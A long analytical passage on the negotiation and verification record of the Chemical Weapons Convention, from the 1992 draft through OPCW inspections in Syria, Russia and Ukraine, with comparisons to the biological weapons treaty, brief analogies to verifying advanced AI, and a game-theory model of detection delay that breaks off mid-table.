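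Several events then moved the talks along. A UN report confirmed Iraq's gas attacks in 1984, and the pictures from Halabja built public support for a ban. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in 1987. In the Gulf War of 1991, American and allied troops faced an army that had recently used gas. Until then the United States, like France, had wanted to keep a "security stock" for retaliation as long as any state with chemical weapons stayed outside the treaty. In May of that year, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), President Bush announced that the United States would give up chemical weapons even for retaliation once the treaty was in force, provided Russia also joined. The right to retaliate, which states had reserved in 1925, disappeared from the draft. The treaty commits parties "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons and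 allows no reservations.

The chemical weapons talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, which had about forty members and worked by consensus, so a majority could not outvote the military powers as it had in the 1970s. In 1992 Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany chaired its chemical weapons committee. According to the Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), he gave each major dispute to an ambassador to moderate, with other delegates as "main advocates". Pakistan and France argued over challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site where another state suspects a violation. India and the United States argued over trade, Iran and the Netherlands over industry, Egypt and Canada over definitions, and China and Japan over old weapons.

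On 22 June von Wagner presented a complete draft in which he had filled the remaining gaps himself. Four days later he defended it in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He wrote that delegates could look at the parts separately, but that "their real significance flows from their entirety". He had aimed for clear basic obligations, with "enough subtlety on matters of implementation" for the rules to develop in practice. The note is the best guide to the bargain, but von Wagner was trying to persuade delegates to accept it, and he describes nearly every settlement as a balance.

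### What counts as a chemical weapon

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and chemical companies now use it in large quantities. In 1974 Japan proposed banning only listed chemicals at first and lengthening the list as inspection methods improved. Such a list goes out of date whenever chemists invent new poisons, as a list of dangerous AI models would whenever developers built new ones.

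The negotiators chose the **general purpose criterion**, which makes any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, a weapon unless its owner means it for a permitted purpose. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) also requires the "types and quantities" to be consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

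Thiodiglycol, a solvent in printing inks and a precursor of mustard gas, shows how this works. A drum of it in an ink factory becomes a weapon if its owner intends to make mustard gas from it. Intentions are hard to prove, so the test of quantities matters in practice. An ink maker that needs five tonnes a year and stores 300 has to explain the excess, even if nobody finds an incriminating order.

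The draft is far less exact about tear gas. About a dozen developing countries wanted to ban it in war. The United States argued that tear gas could be more humane than bullets, for instance in rescuing the crews of downed aircraft. In the last week of negotiations before the June draft, the two sides nearly agreed to ban the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare". The text defines riot control agents but not "method of warfare", so a state can claim that a particular rescue is not warfare. The United States later restated its policy on military use of tear gas in terms meant to fit the treaty.

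The exception for law enforcement is vaguer still. It reads "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Because "domestic" qualifies only the riot control, a state could read the exception as covering its police or soldiers abroad. Algeria stated for the record that it read the whole exception as applying only within a state's own borders, and Peru recorded a similar view but exempted UN peacekeepers. Iran complained that the draft did allow use beyond national borders. Mexico regretted that the committee had never openly discussed an amendment on the subject, and did not know who had opposed it. The American delegate replied that the text "clearly speaks for itself", and Britain, supported by eleven other delegations, denied that national statements had any authority in interpreting it.

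The developing countries got only a sentence on herbicides in the preamble, recognising that other agreements already prohibited their use as a method of warfare. Kenyon explains that the United States feared a new ban would help critics who called its defoliation of Vietnam illegal. It also wanted herbicides to clear the ground around its bases.

Some of the treaty's vague wording worried states that had less to gain from it. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers specially designed munitions and equipment, and Egypt and Iran feared that it might include ordinary military hardware. Von Wagner responded with a statement for the record that the definition did not cover general delivery systems without special features for chemical munitions, but he left the treaty wording unchanged.

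### Schedules and routine inspection

Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every poisonous substance, so the negotiators listed the most worrying chemicals in an annex of three schedules. Riskier chemicals face stricter controls, a principle that Sweden had proposed in the mid-1980s. The Soviet bloc had wanted to ban commercial production of a whole family of phosphorus compounds needed to make nerve agents, but Western governments rejected the ban as too much interference in industry.

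| Group | Examples | What a state must declare | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and key precursors with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | All production in full detail; no more than one tonne a year in the whole country | Systematic, with instruments on site at the main facility |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol | Plants that make, process or consume more than 1 tonne a year of a precursor (100 kg for most toxic chemicals in the schedule) | The heaviest regime for ordinary industry |
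| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites picked at random |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Sites picked at random, from the fourth year |

If an ink factory uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, its government must declare the plant to the OPCW, because the chemical is a Schedule 2 precursor and the factory uses more than one tonne. The Convention also makes the plant liable to routine inspection, because it uses more than ten tonnes. The OPCW and the government agree on how visits will run, and inspectors then check that the purchases of thiodiglycol fit the output of ink and that nobody is making mustard gas. A workshop that uses half a tonne does not have to be declared, but the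 general purpose criterion still applies to it.

The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules. The negotiators took botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, off Schedule 2 at the end of the talks. Some delegations wanted to keep it there because the biological treaty has no inspectors. After its removal, states no longer had a duty to declare it, but a stock of it without a peaceful purpose would still be a chemical weapon.

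The hardest question about industry was how far inspections should go beyond the schedules. A modern plant can often switch from one product to another, so a factory that makes no scheduled chemicals may be able to make them next month. Von Wagner lists the rival slogans as "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow" and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". China thought the scope was much too wide, and Iran predicted that the costs would reach developing countries through higher prices for chemicals. But Peru had hoped to cover more than 30 per cent of the plants capable of making weapons.

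Von Wagner gave supporters of a wide scope the declarations they wanted, but limited and delayed inspections to satisfy opponents. Inspectors could not visit makers of unlisted chemicals until the fourth year, and the parties could still decide otherwise in the third. No site in this group or in Schedule 3 would receive more than two visits a year. Each country would receive at most 20 visits a year across both groups, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites if that was lower. A country with 100 such sites could therefore expect at most 8 visits, and a country with 1,000 sites at most 20. A given site's chance of a visit each year is lower in the country with the larger industry, at about 2 per cent compared with 8 per cent.

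Industry had good reasons to resist inspections, since its plants contain trade secrets, but companies took part in trials before they had any legal duty to admit inspectors. In February 1989 the United States ran a trial inspection of a private chemical plant, and the Soviet Union and others followed at their own plants. Canada held one at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site near Montreal, where it examined, among other things, the effect on confidential business information. Governments also consulted industry associations directly, including at a conference in Canberra in September 1989.

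It is uncertain how much the trials persuaded companies. Kenyon thinks industry leaders had decided early on, for public relations reasons, that they needed to be seen supporting the ban. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were also already visiting nuclear plants, which showed that inspection was workable. The trials probably did more to settle details, such as how much of a site inspectors would need to see. The draft applies declarations to the whole plant site but mostly limits routine inspection to the particular plant within it.

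### Article XI and export controls

Many developing countries wanted restrictions on precursor exports between parties to end when the treaty came into force, in return for opening their factories to inspection. In the 1980s some industrialised states had begun to coordinate these restrictions through the Australia Group. The developing countries suspected that these states were using the fight against proliferation to keep profitable chemical technology to themselves. The industrialised states insisted on each state's sovereign right to control its exports.

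Von Wagner started from a Brazilian diplomat's draft, which required parties to avoid hampering each other's economic development "as far as possible". He strengthened this duty by removing those four words. He also replaced the draft's ban on "arbitrary" trade restrictions with a ban on restrictions "inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the Convention, including any in other international agreements. An importer can argue that blocking sales to a law-abiding state is inconsistent with that purpose because the preamble promises free trade in chemicals, but an exporter can answer that preventing chemical weapons is also part of the purpose.

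In the Conference on Disarmament note, von Wagner gave his personal view that export controls aimed at chemical weapons would lose their legitimacy "to the extent" that the treaty succeeded in excluding the use of such weapons. This standard leaves each exporter to judge how well the treaty is working.

This did not satisfy the strongest critics, so the Australia Group's members made a promise outside the treaty. On 6 August 1992 the Australian ambassador announced that the members would review their controls "with the aim of removing" them for parties that fully complied with the treaty. Peru welcomed the statement. China still complained that the draft did not expressly remove discriminatory restrictions, and Egypt disliked the phrase "shall avoid hampering".

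This trade was unequal because the duty to accept inspection has thresholds in tonnes and dates for compliance, while the promise to review export controls had no deadline. Iran made the same complaint about Article X, which provides for help to states attacked with chemical weapons but lets each party choose what to contribute. The Australia Group still exists, so the developing countries seem to have received less than they hoped for, though the treaty's wording gives them grounds to keep objecting to the group's controls.

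### Challenge inspection and managed access

Routine visits cannot find an undeclared factory. John Walker, who worked on the treaty for the British Foreign Office, explains in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) that challenge inspection was meant to cover this gap, since no routine system could reach every relevant site.

The United States first popularized inspections that no state could refuse with Vice-President Bush's draft of April 1984, under the slogan "anytime, anywhere". But the US Constitution restricts searches of private property, so the compulsory inspections covered only government sites and, after an amendment in 1986, private sites that supplied the government. Soviet diplomats wanted to include all private plants, among them those of American multinationals.

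Britain suggested in 1986 that a state might refuse an inspection in exceptional cases if it offered another way to show that it was complying. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted compulsory inspections without a right of refusal. An American review now warned that foreign inspectors might see military secrets unrelated to chemicals, at a time when stealth aircraft had just emerged from years of secret development. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed inspection rules that gave the inspected state more protection, which some negotiators saw as a retreat. The timing suggests that Washington risked little by proposing "anytime, anywhere" inspections as long as Moscow was sure to refuse. But the published record does not show what American officials intended in 1984, and Bush's draft that year may have been sincere but badly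 thought through.

British officials had meanwhile tested whether inspectors could answer a question about chemical weapons without learning anything else. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990) describes six practice inspections in Britain, some at nuclear weapons sites. Cooper was the British delegation's technical adviser and had an interest in showing that the method worked, but he reports failures too. In the early trials, the hosts contested access at every door. When inspectors finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more access.

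The solution was to let the inspectors choose which parts of a site to see. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let them choose 20 per cent of the bunkers and covered the sensitive parts before letting them in. At a site that designed and made components for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let the inspectors pick up to 20 per cent. According to Cooper, the inspectors could not work out what the building was for, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist.

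Cooper's conclusion that this free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones is too strong. Inspectors who choose 8 zones out of 40 have only a 20 per cent chance of picking the one zone that contains something illegal. If five zones contain something, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 69 per cent. The method would work well against a large programme but much less well against a small hidden stock, though a cautious government might not accept even a one-in-five risk of exposure.

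These techniques became part of managed access, the rules that let an inspected state protect unrelated secrets while answering the inspectors' question. A state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. It must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Britain's trials alone did not satisfy the critics in defence ministries, so the 1991 proposal added further safeguards.

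In the 1992 negotiations the delegations still disagreed widely. Some wanted to give the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and von Wagner mentions a proposal for six months. One group wanted to require a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing committee, before any inspection could start. Others wanted the Council to have no say at the start. To see roughly how the compromise works, suppose a neighbouring state suspects that drums of thiodiglycol from the ink factory are going to an air force base.

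1. The neighbour sends its request to the OPCW. It may hold back the name of the base until 12 hours before the inspectors land.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41 in the final text. Abstentions count in the neighbour's favour, so 11 members can keep the inspection alive by doing nothing.
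3. The host government can propose a different boundary for the site. After up to 24 hours of bargaining it has the final word, but the inspectors must reach the boundary within 36 hours of landing.
4. Inside, both sides negotiate access under the managed access rules. The host normally has up to 48 hours from the first notice until it must open the site, and up to 120 hours if it has secrets to protect.
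5. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether anyone broke the treaty or abused the right to challenge. It can ask whether an abusive challenger should bear some of the cost.

China objected that this was too intrusive and came at too short notice. A sceptic could object instead that it gives too much notice. The host doesn't have to record vehicles leaving the base until 12 hours after the inspectors land, so it may have about a day to drive the drums away unobserved. Traces are harder to remove. Thiodiglycol also forms when mustard gas breaks down in water, so the host would find it hard to explain its presence at an air base.

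Sampling could miss a newly invented poison, though, because a host may insist that the analysis show only whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The general purpose criterion still covers such a poison from the day somebody makes it.

### Old weapons, Russian stocks and council seats

Japan left large quantities of chemical weapons in China in 1945. Many delegations thought that the state where such weapons lay should have to destroy them, while others said this would "punish the victim". China won most of this argument. Under the convention, a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without that state's consent must provide the money, experts and equipment to destroy them, and the other state need only cooperate. Kenyon thinks this obligation was needed to get China's agreement. China criticised much of the draft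 but called these provisions just and balanced.

Von Wagner reports that there would have been no compromise without small differences in wording. For example, each party must destroy "chemical weapons" it owns or has on its territory, but "all chemical weapons" it abandoned elsewhere.

The draft gives precise dates for old weapons in general. Anything made before 1925 counts as old, while weapons made between 1925 and 1946 count only if they have deteriorated too far to use. The negotiators left the test of usability to a later commission. Walker thinks ammunition experts could have settled it quickly, but reports that the commission never agreed on one either. Inspectors relied on criteria that a few member states supplied.

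Russia had the world's largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes. In February 1992 its foreign minister told the Conference that Russia could not guarantee to destroy it within the ten years that everyone had long accepted. Von Wagner kept the ten-year limit in the main text and added an annex that let possessors start slowly and speed up later. The annex also let all the parties together grant an extension of up to five years in return for extra inspections. Iran objected that the world might live with chemical weapons for two more decades. Russia also objected to paying for inspectors to watch the destruction, a cost it estimated at 450 million dollars. It lost on the general rule, but the chairman announced that the commission preparing for the treaty would return to the question.

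Membership of the Executive Council caused the most trouble at the end. Most delegations wanted about 30 members so it could work efficiently, yet each wanted a fair chance of a seat. The Council grew to 41 seats, shared among five regions. Sixteen go "as a rule" to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions, since those states would face the most inspections. Von Wagner claimed that everybody was "equally unhappy" with the result. Iran doubted this. It calculated that a European state had more than a 20 per cent chance of election and an Asian state less than 10 per cent. The Asian states were still arguing over their seats on the final day.

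### Why nobody blocked the text

By August 1992 many delegations disliked the draft. China listed six main drawbacks and had not decided whether to sign. Mexico complained that an arbitrary deadline had ended the real negotiations. The Conference worked by consensus, so any member could have blocked the text, as single states have done in other consensus talks, but none did.

States with reservations about the draft Chemical Weapons Convention let it go forward partly because they had only to agree to send it to the UN General Assembly, which did not commit them to join. Egypt and China said in almost the same words that they did not object to sending it. Many states also thought that failure or delay would be worse. France warned that without a treaty, industrialised countries would tighten their export controls and some states might resort to force. Cuba regretted several gaps in the draft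 but feared that a delay under American "hegemony" would put at risk what the negotiators had already achieved. The Conference on Disarmament sent the text to New York on 3 September 1992.

The package did very little to meet a long-standing demand by Egypt and other Arab governments, which argued that they should not have to renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. In 1989 an Arab member of the Conference vetoed Israel's request to take part in the chemical weapons committee, though by 1992 Israel and several Arab states were attending as observers. In its closing statement, Egypt asked for guarantees against chemical attack until the planet was free of chemical weapons and "all other weapons of mass destruction". The preamble mentions that goal in general terms. Von Wagner could offset factory inspections against trade because the states that wanted one could offer the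 other, but Israel's nuclear arms were not part of the committee's work, and no committee member could offer to give them up. Egypt let the draft go forward but never signed the Convention.

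## How chemical weapons inspection has worked since 1997

The OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, opened in The Hague in 1997 and has about 500 staff. Its annual budget is €83 million (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Inspectors can serve for at most seven years, which spreads the jobs among nations but means the organisation loses experienced staff. In November 2024 the member states let it rehire former inspectors.

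### Routine inspection

The OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections for 2024, 200 of them at industrial sites. An inspector day in the table is one inspector working for one day.

| Type of industrial site | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (weapons and key precursors) | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 (limited peaceful uses) | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 (bulk industrial chemicals) | 10 | 98 | 10 |
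| Unlisted organic chemicals | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |

The OPCW examines the riskier plants more closely, as the negotiators intended, but it visits only a small share of all plants each year. By early 2013, states had declared 5,382 industrial sites. At 200 inspections a year, visiting each site once would take about 27 years, and inspectors return to the riskier ones more often.

No routine industrial visit is known to have uncovered a weapons programme. When the OPCW (2015) announced its 3,000th industry inspection, it reported that the sites visited that day were in compliance. The visits may deter cheating, but the record would probably look much the same if they did not, because a government that wanted nerve gas would be unlikely to make it at a plant it had declared to inspectors.

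### The declared stockpiles

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons in the two most dangerous categories. They were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that still has the OPCW withhold its name. Most specialists take the unnamed state to be South Korea. Inspectors checked the inventories and watched the destruction. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, counts 2,053 inspections at destruction sites. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

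The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline of April 2012. Russia had finished in 2017. In late 2011, when it was clear that the largest possessors would miss the deadline, the member states voted 101 to 1 to let them continue destroying their stockpiles under extra reporting requirements. Iran, which had complained in 1992 about how long destruction might take, cast the only vote against.

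The United States and Russia let foreign inspectors watch them destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. This is the best evidence that states that distrust each other can accept intrusive inspection. It is weaker evidence that inspection caused the disarmament, because the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, long before the treaty existed, and Russia relied on foreign money to build its destruction plants.

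The total also covers only what governments chose to declare. Libya joined in 2004, and inspectors visited for years. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported mustard gas shells that Gaddafi's officials had hidden from the inspectors.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention to avoid an American attack. On 21 August 2013, sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, according to CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* recounts how the United States threatened to strike, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join at once and give up its arsenal. The OPCW's Executive Council gave inspectors the right to visit any site that a member state linked to the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General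 thought the visit unwarranted. This came close to challenge inspection, except that Syria had consented in advance. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had removed by June 2014, during the civil war.

By then Syrian helicopters were dropping chlorine. Syria had no duty to declare chlorine, which is on none of the schedules, but the general purpose criterion makes it a chemical weapon when it is put in a bomb. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether an attack had involved chemicals but not who was responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council therefore created a joint UN–OPCW body to assign blame. It found that the government was responsible for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and that the Islamic State group was responsible for mustard gas attacks.

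Inspection helped investigators trace the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun. Chemists compared samples from the attack with the precursor that Syria had surrendered in 2014, and the investigators concluded that the sarin had very probably come from the same stock. Russia then vetoed renewal of the joint body's mandate, which lapsed in November 2017. The Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage?* attributes the lapse to deep divisions in the Security Council, particularly Russian criticism of the investigators.

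Western governments took the question to the Conference of the States Parties in The Hague, where every member has one vote and none has a veto. The Conference can decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those voting yes or no, and in June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017, and chlorine at Saraqib and Douma in early 2018.

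Syria refused to deal with the team, which relied on witnesses, laboratory results, videos and outside experts. The most disputed finding concerned the deaths of 43 people in Douma. In 2019 somebody leaked an internal engineering assessment that doubted whether aircraft had dropped the gas cylinders, and Russia and Syria emphasized it. An OPCW inquiry concluded that the two former inspectors who had criticized the finding had not seen all the evidence. The episode did little to change governments' positions, but it damaged the claim that the inspectors were politically impartial.

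In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. The decision needed the votes of 28 of the 41 members and passed 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. It had never done this to a member before. The suspension probably had little effect on Syrian conduct, because reports of new gas attacks had almost stopped by then as the fighting slowed.

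President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. At the end of that year, 19 questions about Syria's declaration were still open, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) recorded the new government's promise of a full new declaration and "unfettered access". Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared. The inspectors had rightly questioned the old declaration for ten years, but it took a change of government to produce the bombs.

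### Novichok

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who had sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, died that July. Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, which a state can request on its own territory. The OPCW's experts took their own samples, and in April the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made it. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret.

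Russia denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation with Britain. The Executive Council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. The number of abstentions suggests that many governments did not want to take sides between two permanent members of the Security Council. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the attack.

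Novichoks were already illegal as weapons in 2018, but they were on none of the schedules, so a state under inspection could have stopped inspectors from testing for them. In November 2019 the Conference partly fixed this by adding families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. It was the first change to the schedules, and Russia joined the consensus.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia and was later treated in Berlin. At Germany's request, the OPCW investigated and found a Novichok that was not even on the enlarged list. The following year 45 states put formal questions to Russia under the Convention, and Russia replied with questions of its own. The OPCW reliably identified the poison in both cases because the victims were in countries that wanted the answer, but its inspectors never saw the laboratories that might have made it.

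### Ukraine and the 2026 conference

In 2024 the US government formally concluded that Russia was using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and riot control agents against Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits. After the first visit, two laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the Dnipropetrovsk region. The Convention forbids using tear gas "as a method of warfare". The negotiators never defined the phrase, but it seems clearly to cover tear gas used on a front line.

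The visits have not settled who used the gas. Ukraine had collected the samples itself, and the OPCW's report on 2024 does not assign blame. The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that later visits confirmed Russia's use, but the laboratory results cannot establish that. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, said in November 2026 that Russia regularly gives the OPCW data on Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026).

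The member states have punished Russia through elections. On 24 November 2026, at the latest annual conference, Russia received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia in the vote for the Eastern European seats on the Executive Council. UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) notes that this was its fourth defeat in a row. The 1992 seat formula favours the country with the largest chemical industry in each region, almost certainly Russia in Eastern Europe, but only "as a rule". Tarabrin objected that states with common military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council, as Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026) reports. The complaint is partisan, but a Council without Russia does have less chance of persuading Russia. There is little sign that isolation has changed how Russian troops fight.

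The same conference also faced a shortage of money. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid in full. She told staff that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of munitions in Syria may also stop. The timing is bad. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) describes important progress there since Assad's fall.

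### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Convention entered into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested an investigation of alleged use under the Convention's formal procedure. The negotiators had argued longer over challenge inspections than over any other tool, yet governments have kept accusing each other of violations without requesting one.

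The OPCW's own explanation is that the drafters had a different political world in mind, and that states now prefer improvised missions and technical assistance visits to challenge inspections. This explanation has considerable merit. A victim can invite inspectors to its own territory without confronting anybody, and they can arrive quickly. But these visits can only show whether somebody used poison in a given place. Challenge inspection was meant to find out whether a suspected state is hiding a stock at home.

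The risk to the accuser probably explains more. A government that demands an inspection must reveal something about its intelligence, and it invites a demand in return. Inspectors who see only part of a site can also easily miss a small stock, and the suspect could then cite the result in its defence for years. Demanding an inspection is therefore least attractive when the suspected stock is small, as a laboratory batch of Novichok would be.

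Some defenders argue that the possibility of a challenge inspection deters cheating. Nobody can test this properly, but the Syrian and Russian cases count against it, since neither government seems to have been deterred. Disuse may also make an inspection harder to request, because a first request after so many years would look like an extraordinary insult, whereas an annual one might look routine.

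Many member states have neglected preparations for inspections that the treaty requires. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies for inspectors to use. Because the notice period is 12 hours, settling a frequency after inspectors arrive could use up the time they most need.

### The treaty without inspectors

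Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and soon expanded its biological weapons programme under cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Outsiders could not settle the matter because they had no right to inspect. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

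From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol of about 200 pages to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It provided for declarations of relevant laboratories, visits, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would not catch determined cheats but would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. Other governments also had objections and may have been glad to let it take the blame. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that a stronger treaty is unlikely soon, but that it would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

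Comparing the chemical and biological weapons treaties is a poor test of whether inspection works, although the Soviet biological programme is an obvious argument for it. An army that wants to fight with chemicals needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes, along with shells and depots. A state can grow a biological weapon from a small vial within weeks, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and destroy it as quickly. Many of the germs also exist in nature, so a positive sample proves less. The American complaint that inspectors would miss cheats was therefore more serious for biological weapons than it would have been for chemical ones. The Soviet Union also built up Biopreparat during the Cold War, while the OPCW began work after it.

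Iraq suggests that the difficulty can sometimes be overcome. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors with very broad powers noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. When confronted with this, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons, and it disclosed more after a senior official defected that August. The inspectors had found the evidence in purchase records and did not need to find any germs. But they had their powers because Iraq had lost a war, and no state has voluntarily accepted anything like them.

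Russia is a closer comparison because it belonged to both treaties. Under inspection it destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but it seems to have kept the capacity to make small amounts of Novichok. The chemical inspectorate was effective against large stockpiles but missed what could fit in a laboratory. Some of the gap between the treaties may therefore come from the size of what had to be found. This suggests that a large computing centre for training advanced AI would be easier to detect than a copied model.

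### Did inspection change what states did?

Caves and Carus (2022), in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*, note that in the OPCW's first fifteen years no member was known to have used chemical weapons, and that members took nearly all important decisions by consensus. This record could mean that inspection had built trust. It could also mean that the states most likely to use chemical weapons, such as Syria, had not joined, and that the rest had already decided they could do without them.

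The sceptic has the stronger case on detection. Libya and Syria both hid weapons from inspectors, and those weapons came to light after their governments fell. There is no clear case of the OPCW finding a secret stockpile in a state determined to keep it. The optimist can reasonably reply that inspection in Syria should be judged by the weapons it removed and the evidence it produced. Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and their destruction left Assad with far less sarin. Investigators later used samples from that stock to link his forces to the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

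Russia's protection of Syria mattered a great deal, but it had limits. Russia could stop the Security Council from punishing Syria and could end the joint investigation, but it could not stop the member states in The Hague from naming the culprit or taking away Syria's vote. Russia also helped at times, since the disarmament of 2013 depended on its cooperation. The failure was in enforcement, and Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the Syrian and Russian cases. He adds that nobody should expect compliance to stay constant, and suggests that agreements on advanced AI should aim to gain time for safety research. That aim is reasonable, but it would require more of inspectors than the chemical treaty did. Assad's hidden bombs never threatened the other members' security very much, so they could wait ten years for them. A state that secretly trained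 a far more capable AI model might gain a decisive advantage long before anyone could prove it.

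## Models and statistics on reciprocity

How long states can safely wait for proof of cheating depends on what the cheater gains in the meantime. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives an exact answer in simple cases. Political scientists have also used it to predict which laws of war armies will keep, and have tested the predictions against twentieth-century wars.

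### Why delay undermines a promise

In one model, two states have promised each other not to build a certain weapon, and in every round each state either complies or cheats. A state gets the most, T, when it cheats while the other complies. It gets R when both comply and a smaller amount, P, when both cheat. Each state values a payoff next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now, so a d close to 1 describes a patient government that expects to face its rival for a long time.

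Suppose both governments comply until they find the other cheating, and then cheat for good. Let k be the number of rounds in which a cheater gets T before its victim answers. A government that is tempted can compare two totals:

- If it always complies, it gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
- If it cheats, it gets T for k rounds and P in every later round, which adds up to (T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k)/(1 − d).

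Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Cancelling 1 − d and rearranging gives:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

T − R is what a state gains per round by cheating unanswered, and T − P is what it loses per round once the answer comes. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Restraint holds if the answer takes six rounds to come, because 0.9^6 is 0.531, but not if it takes seven, because 0.9^7 is 0.478. The discounted total from complying is 30. The total from cheating is 14 if the answer comes after one round, 28.7 after six and 30.9 after seven.

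The longest delay that restraint can survive changes a great deal with the other numbers:

| Case | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|
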